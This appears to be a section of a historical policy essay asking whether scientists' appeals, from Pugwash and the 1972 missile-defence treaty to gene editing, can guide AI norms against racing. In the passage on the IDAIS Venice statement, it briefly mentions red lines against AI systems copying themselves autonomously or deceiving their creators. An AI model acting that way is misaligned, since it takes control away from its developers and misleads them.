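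### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

The case that Pugwash influenced governments is much stronger for the second treaty, which limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s American scientists reached the counterintuitive conclusion that these systems were dangerous, for two reasons.

The first is that defence accelerates the arms race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 warheads and believes that 50 must be able to reach its enemy to deter an attack. The enemy builds interceptors that can stop 60. Only 40 warheads would get through, so the country needs at least ten more, and since it can't be sure how well the interceptors work, it will probably build far more. The enemy sees the larger arsenal and orders more interceptors.

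The other reason is that, in a crisis, a side with defences gains by attacking first. It can destroy many of the other side's missiles on the ground and use its interceptors against the few that remain. Each side knows this, so each is under pressure to strike before the other does.

Missile defenses were already prompting a buildup of offensive weapons. The Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963, and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

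If Pugwash helped to bring about the treaty, American scientists must have brought their argument to Soviet colleagues, and those colleagues must have accepted it and passed it on to Soviet leaders, who must then have acted on it. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

The Americans almost certainly took the argument to the Soviets. They had worked it out at home and could present it at Pugwash. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists the members of an arms-control seminar that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held around 1960, including Wiesner, the chemist Paul Doty, and Kissinger, who later became President Nixon's national security adviser. Doty later co-chaired the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which grew out of Pugwash and met after its conferences between 1961 and 1975. His Soviet co-chair was Mikhail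 Millionshchikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who also led the Soviet Pugwash group.

We also have fairly good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side should stay vulnerable to the other, and Evangelista and colleagues write that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The idea was hard to accept because Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an American attack coming. Accounts of Millionshchikov's views differ. They suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence in January 1964, and that he had become more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. The smaller meetings seem to have mattered more than the conferences, although the conferences had made them possible.

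The evidence that these scientists then persuaded their government is mostly circumstantial. Several of them, or their superiors at the Academy, knew members of the small group of leaders who decided arms-control policy. Soviet political leaders also noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 Pugwash conference. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. But there is hardly any record of a scientist putting the argument to a leader directly, though such conversations may have gone unrecorded because of Soviet secrecy.

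By the early 1970s the Soviet government was using the American argument in public and in private talks with the United States. It may have come to believe the argument, or it may have borrowed the Americans' language to make a deal easier.

In the United States, opposition to missile defence came from suburban residents as well as scientists. President Johnson approved a national system in 1967, under pressure from Richard Nixon, who accused him of letting the Soviets get ahead. The army then decided to put the nuclear-armed interceptors on the edges of large cities, and residents objected. According to von Hippel, Congress began to listen to the system's scientific critics only after that, and Nixon, by then president, eventually traded the system for limits on the Soviet one. Pugwash may therefore help explain why the Soviet Union was willing to sign, but it explains much less about the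 United States.

The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the countries reduced this to one site each. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### How much credit does Pugwash deserve?

The most striking claim for Pugwash comes from a Soviet document. In September 1972, four months after the treaty, Millionshchikov prepared a report on the first fifteen years of the conferences for the leadership of the Academy of Sciences. Evangelista, who found it in the Academy's archive, quotes its statement that several Pugwash proposals "were used in working out international agreements and treaties". Millionshchikov named six:

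- the Limited Test Ban Treaty, another name for the Partial Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons
- the Seabed Treaty, against placing them on the ocean floor
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, which capped the superpowers' long-range missiles.

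Millionshchikov's report was internal, so it was not propaganda for foreigners, and its readers knew something of the facts. But as Evangelista and colleagues point out, he headed the Soviet group and wanted the state to keep supporting it. He therefore had good reason to list as many treaties as he plausibly could. Even if negotiators used a proposal, they may not have needed it.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the most detailed study of the Soviet side, Evangelista credits Pugwash scientists with a significant influence on the decision to limit missile defence. Von Hippel states more definitely that American scientists convinced their Soviet counterparts, who convinced their leaders. He cites Evangelista, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

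Kraft and Sachse are more doubtful that anyone can show how much influence Pugwash had. Many of its early histories were written by participants, above all Rotblat, and described scientists overcoming the divisions of the Cold War. That account is difficult to check because the organisation's leaders preferred conversation to letters, avoided putting sensitive matters on paper and dealt with officials whose own records often remain secret. Kraft and Sachse don't conclude that Pugwash had no influence, but they suggest that historians should worry less about measuring it, and that the organisation's survival is a sign that governments found it useful. Survival is reasonable evidence of usefulness, but a government can value a channel for gathering intelligence or spreading its own views without changing its policy.

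Soviet leaders also had reasons of their own to limit missile defence. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, wanted an arms-control agreement that would improve relations with the United States. American officials had argued against missile defence directly to his government. Evangelista also cites the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and the fact that the two arsenals were by then roughly equal, so neither side had to accept being weaker.

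How much the scientists influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty depends a lot on whether Soviet leaders still believed missile defence could work. If their advisers had told them it could not, they gave up almost nothing by signing and would probably have done so without any prompting from scientists. If they still had hopes for it, signing was a sacrifice, and the argument that defences would make the Soviet Union less safe could have persuaded them to make it. We cannot tell from the surviving evidence which was the case.

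In either case the scientists were recommending what Soviet leaders already had reasons to want. The evidence best supports the claim that Pugwash can tip a decision a government is close to making. There is no comparable evidence that the scientists persuaded a firmly opposed government to change its position. Pugwash is also famous because people believe it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what unofficial talks between scientists usually achieve, though it shows what they may achieve at their best.

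The treaty changed less than the scientists had hoped. The manifesto's signatories had wanted to end the arms race, but the treaty limited only one part of it. Neither country was about to build a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet arsenal continued to grow until the mid-1980s. The 1972 agreements did make later negotiations easier, because each government had now accepted, at least outwardly, that it should not try to protect itself from the other's retaliation.

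### Is 2018 too early a date to judge the AI norms?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came fifteen years after it. On the same timetable, counting from the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, the first AI treaty would have come in 2023 and the second would come in 2032. Neither nuclear treaty existed in 1960, three years after Pugwash began. By this standard, it was too early in 2018 to know whether the AI researchers had failed.

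The argument has some force, but it relies on the demands that succeeded. Pugwash scientists asked in 1957 for a suspension of all nuclear tests, and states did not open a comprehensive test ban for signature until 1996, 39 years later. They also asked for an end to the arms race, which has not happened. A long delay therefore doesn't show whether a demand will eventually succeed.

A more useful comparison is what governments were doing at the same stage. By 1960 the three nuclear powers had paused their tests and were negotiating a ban, and the first official advisers were about to join the Pugwash meetings. In 2018 states were at least discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW, so the norm against an arms race in those weapons was not obviously behind. It looks weaker now, since ministers were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, eleven years after the first letter on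 the subject. The norm against racing to build advanced AI had nothing comparable in 2018, when no major power was negotiating about it. OpenAI has since dropped the most specific version of that norm.

The Cold War timetable may also be a poor guide to US-China relations. Evangelista notes that Pugwash was valuable as one of the few channels through which Soviet and American scientists met, whereas Chinese and American experts have many other contacts. The Soviet economy was always smaller than the American one and fell further behind from the 1970s, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits, while China's economy has been growing relative to America's. Evangelista leaves it open whether Chinese leaders would listen to their scientists as Soviet leaders sometimes did.

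Pugwash scientists spent those six years meeting rather than waiting for their manifesto to take effect. By September 1962 they had held ten conferences, and many of the same people from both blocs attended repeatedly. An open letter doesn't start a process like that, however many people sign it, so for most of the AI appeals it is unclear what would have developed with more time.

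## Which other scientists' appeals reached states, and which did not?

It is hard to tell from Pugwash alone how much scientists' access to governments matters. Comparing it with six other appeals helps, because they had different combinations of access, public attention, enforcement and cost.

### The Franck Report, June 1945

Five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American bomb project, wrote to the government to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Their chairman was James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a surprise attack would start a nuclear arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapons. It proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on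 a barren island before representatives of its wartime allies, and then offer to renounce it under international supervision.

They also argued to officials who thought such an agreement impossible that the race would begin in earnest once other countries knew the bomb worked, so the United States should delay revealing it and extend its lead. They therefore considered an early attack a mistake whether or not an agreement was possible. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

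Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save.

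The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson saw the report. But in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) write that he responded by asking for the opinion of his Scientific Panel (Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer). The idea of a demonstration did reach the panel. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that some fellow scientists wanted one, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, whereas Franck's committee had proposed it mainly to make a post-war agreement possible.

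The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on nuclear policy, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning. It sided with the panel on 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. Franck and his colleagues were insiders, but their argument arrived after the first recommendation, and scientists with better access gave the opposite advice. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later said they had felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

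The Franck Report scientists could not appeal to voters instead, because the report was secret. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Manhattan Project censors had cut several sentences, apparently for political reasons, from the version first made public in May 1946. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration would have stopped the race even if Stimson had agreed to one, given Stalin's paranoia.

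### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946, a few months after the war, the US government took up the scientists' idea of international control. The secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which relied on a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, a public administrator, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead and proposed an international authority to own and run all the world's dangerous nuclear facilities.

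The consultants thought that inspection alone would not work, since a state could use the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations or for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

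President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, presented the proposal to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and offered to stop making American bombs and dispose of existing ones once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy the weapons first and then discuss how to enforce the ban. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

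In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several obstacles might each have been enough to cause it. Two of these would arise in almost any arms-control agreement. One is the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. The other is inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to foreign spying.

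Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his government appeared to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved a Soviet proposal for inspection bodies. Skobel'tsyn's advice seems to have changed the Soviet negotiating position, but the bomb programme continued.

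The plan therefore shows that official sponsorship in one country is not enough when its main rival refuses. It is a poorer test of what a fully committed sponsor could achieve because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

### The Göttingen declaration, 1957

On 12 April 1957, three months before the first Pugwash conference, eighteen West German nuclear physicists published a declaration against their government's plans to equip the new army with atomic weapons. They included Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission. Supporters of the plans called the weapons "tactical", but the physicists explained that each would be about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen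 Manifesto against nuclear weapons*, they asked West Germany to give up atomic weapons voluntarily.

The physicists also made a promise much like the AI researchers' 2018 pledge. In the *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) refused to take part in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, but said they would keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

The eighteen signatories had tried official channels first. As minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss chaired the commission that advised on nuclear policy, and Hahn was one of his three deputies, according to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?* (2007). Members of its working group on nuclear physics tried to stop the plans from inside, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, but by then Strauss had become defence minister. Lorenz, in a doctoral thesis on the eighteen, calls them a "blocked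 elite" and treats their declaration partly as a public relations measure.

The declaration made headlines around the world, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer met several of the signatories within days. But he won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament approved nuclear-capable weapons for the army, though the warheads would remain in American hands. West Germany never built a bomb of its own, but the declaration can't be the original reason, because Adenauer had already promised his allies in 1954 not to build one. The declaration may have made that promise harder to abandon.

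The physicists' refusal to work on the weapons gave them little leverage over the government because the Americans could supply the warheads.

### The ban on biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

In 1966 scientists organised a protest against chemical and biological weapons. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (The Harvard Crimson, 1966) compared it to the physicists' lobbying of 1946. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had persuaded over 5,000 scientists to sign a petition, but President Johnson did not end the American programme.

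Meselson got better access in 1969, when Kissinger, a Harvard colleague, went to work for President Nixon. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the weapons, and that Kissinger ran into Meselson at an airport. The formal review began in May. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, that circulated privately that September. Meselson was therefore supplying arguments while officials were still deciding, which Franck had been unable to do. In November Nixon renounced biological weapons.

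Nixon had other reasons for renouncing biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and renouncing them was a way to suggest that they had little military value. The same article mentions the criticism Nixon faced for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam. Secret field trials had in fact shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for that purpose. Meselson himself argued that biological weapons were "militarily inconvenient".

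Meselson's personal influence is clearer in a smaller decision a few months later, when Nixon extended the policy to toxins, poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that decision to Meselson alone, though in the introduction to an interview with him. In the larger decision, scientists made a good case for something that also suited the president.

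The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It legally bound its members not to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, note that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

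States adopted the ban even though it had no inspections, but the lack of inspections made it easier to break. Without them, the United States also couldn't prove it had stopped. Some former Soviet weapons scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### The 1975 recombinant-DNA meeting

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to suspend some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, for example. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed.

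The following February about 150 scientists met in California, along with lawyers, government officials and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. Most agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the meeting with leading to the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976.

Few of the other appeals had as direct a route to government as the biologists' did. The biologists had asked the NIH to act, and the agency already funded much of the research in question. It did not need a vote in Congress or an agreement with another government. A laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its grant, and its university had good reason to watch its staff because it could lose money too.

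The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money, and this gap grew as genetic engineering became a business. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension that existed from the start between safety and commercial hopes. Members of Congress proposed laws to cover industry, but none passed. Other countries adopted comparable guidelines, so the restraint spread without a treaty.

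The scientists have a stronger claim to credit for this outcome than for any of the others, though they may also have wanted to write the rules before legislators did. They asked for much less than the nuclear scientists had. Biologists would do their experiments more carefully and keep their government funding, and no country had to give up a weapon. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 as the experiments came to seem safer than people had feared.

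### The gene-editing statement, December 2015

The most recent appeal came in 2015, the same year as the first AI letters. That December, scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Washington to discuss new methods of editing human genes. The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the meeting (Royal Society, *International Gene Editing Summit*, 2015). The greatest concern was whether doctors should edit embryos, sperm or eggs to produce children, who would pass the changes on to their descendants.

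The organising committee supported laboratory research on embryos, provided nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. In LaBarbera's summary, the committee thought clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved questions of safety and efficacy. The committee also wanted broad agreement in society first. It did not recommend a permanent ban. BioCentury's *International gene editing summit kicks can down the road* (2015) criticised it for putting off setting any standards or timetable.

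The statement did not prevent the first clear breach. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The summit's organisers condemned the work. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited human embryo can carry up to seven years in prison.

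The scandal explains the new law better than the statement does. China's ministry rules had prohibited the practice since 2003 but carried no specific criminal penalties, and legislators acted only after a scientist had publicly ignored those rules. According to Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*, the committee itself observed in 2015 that many nations already had bans. In the United States, Congress blocked clinical trials of the technique within weeks of the first summit, but a House committee had proposed the measure months earlier.

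The AI researchers could not point to a comparable body of existing law when they asked developers and states not to race. Gene editing is also easier to regulate in one respect, because a regulator can define the forbidden act as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It is much harder to define when a laboratory has begun to cut corners because of a competitor.

### How the cases compare

The table scores these six cases and the two Pugwash treaties on five measures:

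- **Official access** is high if the scientists could put their case to the people who decided, and medium if they reached only advisers or lower officials.
- **Public salience** is the attention the issue received from the public when governments were deciding.
- **Verification or enforcement** covers any means of checking or punishing a breach in the agreement or rule, whether or not states adopted it.
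- **Cost to the state** is what officials seem to have thought they would give up. As far as possible, it rests on evidence other than whether they agreed.
- **Uptake** is the highest of the five steps that any state took on the scientists' main request, whatever its reasons.

| Case | Official access | Public salience | Verification or enforcement | Cost to the state | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
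| Franck Report, 1945 | Medium: reached official advisers, perhaps not Stimson | None: the report was secret | Weak: only outlined possible controls | High: a weapon that might end the war | None |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High in the US, low in the Soviet Union | High after Hiroshima | Strong on paper: international ownership and penalties | High: both wanted the bomb | National policy in the US, with no agreement between states |
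| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | Medium: seats on an advisory commission | High: headlines worldwide | None | Medium: weaker forces than its allies had | None at the time |
| Biological weapons ban, 1969–72 | High in the US, through Kissinger | Medium: part of the criticism over Vietnam | None that worked: no inspections | Low for the US, unclear for the Soviet Union | Legally bound |
| Recombinant-DNA rules, 1975–76 | High: the NIH acted on the request | Medium: the press covered the meeting | Strong for laboratories with NIH grants | Low: research continued | National policy |
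| Gene-editing statement, 2015 | Medium: national academies advise governments | Low in 2015, high after November 2018 | None in the statement, prison in China from 2021 | Low: a medical use that was not yet safe | National policy |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Medium: advisers attended Pugwash | High: fear of fallout | Strong: rivals could detect the banned tests | Low: underground tests continued | Legally bound |
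| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | High on the Soviet side, medium in the US | Medium: protests near planned US sites | Strong: satellites could see large sites | Disputed: low if the defences could not work | Legally bound |

Some of these scores are debatable. West Germany became legally bound not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, but that was eighteen years after the Göttingen declaration and under a different government. China's law on edited embryos carries prison sentences but counts only as national policy, because the fifth step requires a treaty that binds the state itself. The biological weapons ban gets the highest score for uptake despite the Soviet breach, because uptake does not measure compliance.

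The score for how much a state would lose by heeding the scientists is the least certain. Nixon's advisers called biological weapons unnecessary during the same review that led him to give them up, so their judgement is not fully independent of the decision. For the Soviet Union, there is little evidence except its behaviour. It would be circular to infer from the secret programme that the Soviet Union had much to lose, and then use that to explain the programme.

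With that caution, access alone does not predict the outcome. Scientists in the United States had excellent access in 1946 and helped write the government's proposal, but no agreement followed. Public attention doesn't predict it either, since it was high for both the Göttingen declaration and the test ban. States made no commitments to one another in the two cases where they would clearly have had to give up a lot. But that is only two cases, and in one of them, the Franck case, the request never had a fair hearing.

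### Why famous cases mislead

These eight cases are not a random sample of the appeals that scientists have made. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists made 100 appeals to governments and five succeeded. Historians would probably remember all five successes and perhaps five failures that a disaster later made famous. Anyone who studied those ten would think that half of all appeals succeed, when the true figure is one in twenty.

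The same bias can distort conclusions about why appeals succeed. If many of the forgotten scientists also had friends in government, then access is less useful than it looks. The petition that Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, circulated in July 1945 might have been forgotten too. More than 130 people at two of the bomb project's sites signed it, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. People remember it because the bombing followed, and an unread petition with no such event after it would be very hard to find.

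The cases are also not independent. Rabinowitch drafted the Franck Report and later helped run Pugwash, and Born signed both the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the Göttingen declaration. Berg and David Baltimore, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, sat on the committee that wrote the gene-editing statement forty years later. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) opens by recalling how scientists had handled recombinant DNA. Later scientists copied methods that seemed to have worked, so the eight cases provide less evidence than eight independent ones would.

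Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the whole struggle over nuclear control from 1943 to 1951 as close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend looking at how people made decisions and putting less weight on the final outcome. In the biological weapons case, for example, we can see when Meselson gained access to Kissinger and what other reasons Nixon had for renouncing the weapons, which is more informative than the fact that a treaty followed.

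Even a biased sample can disprove a general rule, because one exception is enough. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, shows that states will sometimes ban a weapon without any means of checking compliance. Estimating how often they do so would require a list of appeals chosen without regard to fame or success, including those that governments never answered.

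## Did it matter that governments were not in the room?

No ministry drafted or signed any of the six AI texts of 2015 to 2018, and nobody asked one to carry out the norm against racing to build advanced AI. This could largely explain why the norm did not bind governments, because a commitment tends to survive inside a government only if some office is responsible for it. Officials who have negotiated an agreement usually have to report on it and answer for it when another country complains. When the British government replied to the Lords committee in 2018, no department stood to suffer for leaving racing out. By contrast, 42 governments backed the OECD's principles from the start.

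However, a government can be involved in an appeal like these in four ways, and they don't always go together:

1. It signs, which means that it formally puts its name to the text.
2. It takes part. Its officials discuss the text or help to write it, with or without the power to commit anyone.
3. It is an addressee, because the text contains a request to governments.
4. It has a private channel to the authors, who can put their case to decision-makers in confidence.

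No national government signed any of the six texts. Alex Sobel, the British MP who signed the 2018 pledge, could not commit his government to it. The texts addressed states only about weapons, most clearly in the August 2017 letter to the members of the CCW.

Some officials took part in the 2017 conference, although the Future of Life Institute described the participants as leaders from academia and industry. *Participants & Attendees* (2017), the institute's conference booklet, lists about 150 people. One was a serving national official, Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence services. Irakli Beridze worked for a UN institute on crime and justice, and the astronomer Martin Rees sat in the House of Lords. Two researchers worked at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Others had left government, including Angela Kane, the UN's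 head of disarmament until 2015, and Stephen Cave, a former British diplomat.

The booklet lists nobody from a foreign or defence ministry. Matheny could have taken the principles back to Washington, but his agency funded research and did not make policy on weapons or on competition between AI companies.

### Could a state break a rule written for "teams"?

Principle 5 applies to "teams developing AI systems". In a March 2017 note, the Future of Life Institute (2017) explained that the principle was about companies racing. In the institute's article on the principle, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) wrote mostly about firms competing for money, prestige and market power. One philosopher she interviewed mentioned countries that have a stake in secrecy. Conn also asked how to draw in companies outside the West, especially in China, but did not discuss what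 governments should do.

Suppose a government promises a large contract to whichever of two laboratories first builds a system. Both hurry, and one skips its safety tests. That laboratory has broken Principle 5. The government created the pressure but has not broken the principle, and this would be true even if it had also relaxed its own safety laws to speed things up. A minister could sincerely support the principle and still think only the laboratories were responsible for following it.

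Principle 5 does not mention governments. That is a weakness in the drafting, but it doesn't explain why governments left racing out. Principle 6, that AI systems should be safe and secure, and Principle 7, that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, do not mention governments either, yet governments turned similar ideas into duties for companies. They could have done the same with Principle 5, for example by requiring laboratories to tell each other about safety failures. The August 2017 letter did go to the states that could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they have not begun to do so.

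No officials helped draft any of the 23 principles, so their absence also can't explain why governments accepted the general ones and ignored those on racing.

### Access without signatures

Governments did not sign the Pugwash scientists' statements either, but according to Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, the scientists had channels to the highest levels of government. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed containers of instruments that would monitor earth tremors remotely. In 1967 a Pugwash working group went through the American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposed changes to make them more acceptable.

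Street has an interest in crediting Pugwash. The black boxes also did not settle the dispute over inspections, since the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. But in both cases the scientists were working on a problem negotiators faced at the time. A private channel makes this possible because scientists can suggest a partial solution, hear an official's objection and return with a different solution. The signatories of an open letter have to decide what to ask for before they know what the objections will be.

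Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, writes that AI researchers could reach senior decision-makers in politics as well as in companies. He adds that campaigners at the CCW talked privately with diplomats and correctly anticipated what different national delegations would want. He also credits AI researchers and campaigners with proposing Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. A group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, which indicated that it would base its AI regulation on their work.

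Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose three founders were at the 2017 conference, so he was partly assessing his own circle and may have overestimated its influence. Even so, the British centre and the European guidelines suggest that experts could reach governments. Their influence there was mostly on general ethics, so a simple lack of access can't explain why the norms against racing did not bind governments.

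A better version of this explanation is that the researchers lacked access to rival governments at the same time. Pugwash brought together scientists from both blocs, some of whom could report to their own leaders. The 2017 booklet lists only one participant with a Chinese employer, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the internet company Baidu, and none from a Russian institution. Even with excellent access to Washington, the researchers could not have told American officials whether China would hold back too, which is the first thing those officials would need to know before agreeing not to race. Similarly, only one government sponsored the Baruch Plan.

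### Leverage over employers

AI researchers had more power over their employers than over governments. Belfield attributes this to bargaining power, meaning the ability to make the other side worse off by refusing to agree. Companies could not easily replace AI specialists. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

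His main example is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and in April, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter opposing it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published its AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract. Also in spring 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre they believed was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.

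These letters worked within months because the signatories could refuse to cooperate. Belfield calls the employees a veto player, a political science term for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The government and Google's managers could not expand military work at the company if the people who would have to do it refused.

But Google's employees had no veto over the Department of Defense, which could look for another contractor. Belfield observed that Palantir, a data-analysis company that depends on large clients, is less exposed to public opinion than Google. The Göttingen physicists had no veto either, because the Americans could supply the atomic weapons they refused to build. Belfield also warned that the employees' power might shrink as universities trained more specialists, and noted that few employees belonged to unions.

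Google's employees had also asked for something easier than avoiding a race. They wanted the company to give up one kind of work, which it could do while developing civilian AI as fast as before. Slowing down all its AI research would have put Google at risk of being overtaken by a competitor.

### Attempts to repair the gap

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) come closest to supplying the missing contact between rivals. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Western and Chinese scientists have taken part, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

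In the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants also called directly on states to prepare for AI emergencies and support research on verification. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself autonomously or deceiving its creators. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, countries could enforce the standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. There is no sign so far that any government has adopted these proposals. The scientists may have had some private influence, which would be hard to detect, as it was with Pugwash.

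The Rome Declaration of July 2026 had more prominent backers. Over 200 people attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, much of it held on the pope's estate at Castel Gandolfo. Pugwash was an organising partner (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026). Clarke (*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026) reports that AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came, along with religious leaders and nuclear weapons researchers. IPS (2026) also mentions former heads of state and government. One of them, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, signed the declaration (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). Neither Pugwash nor Clarke mentions a serving government official.

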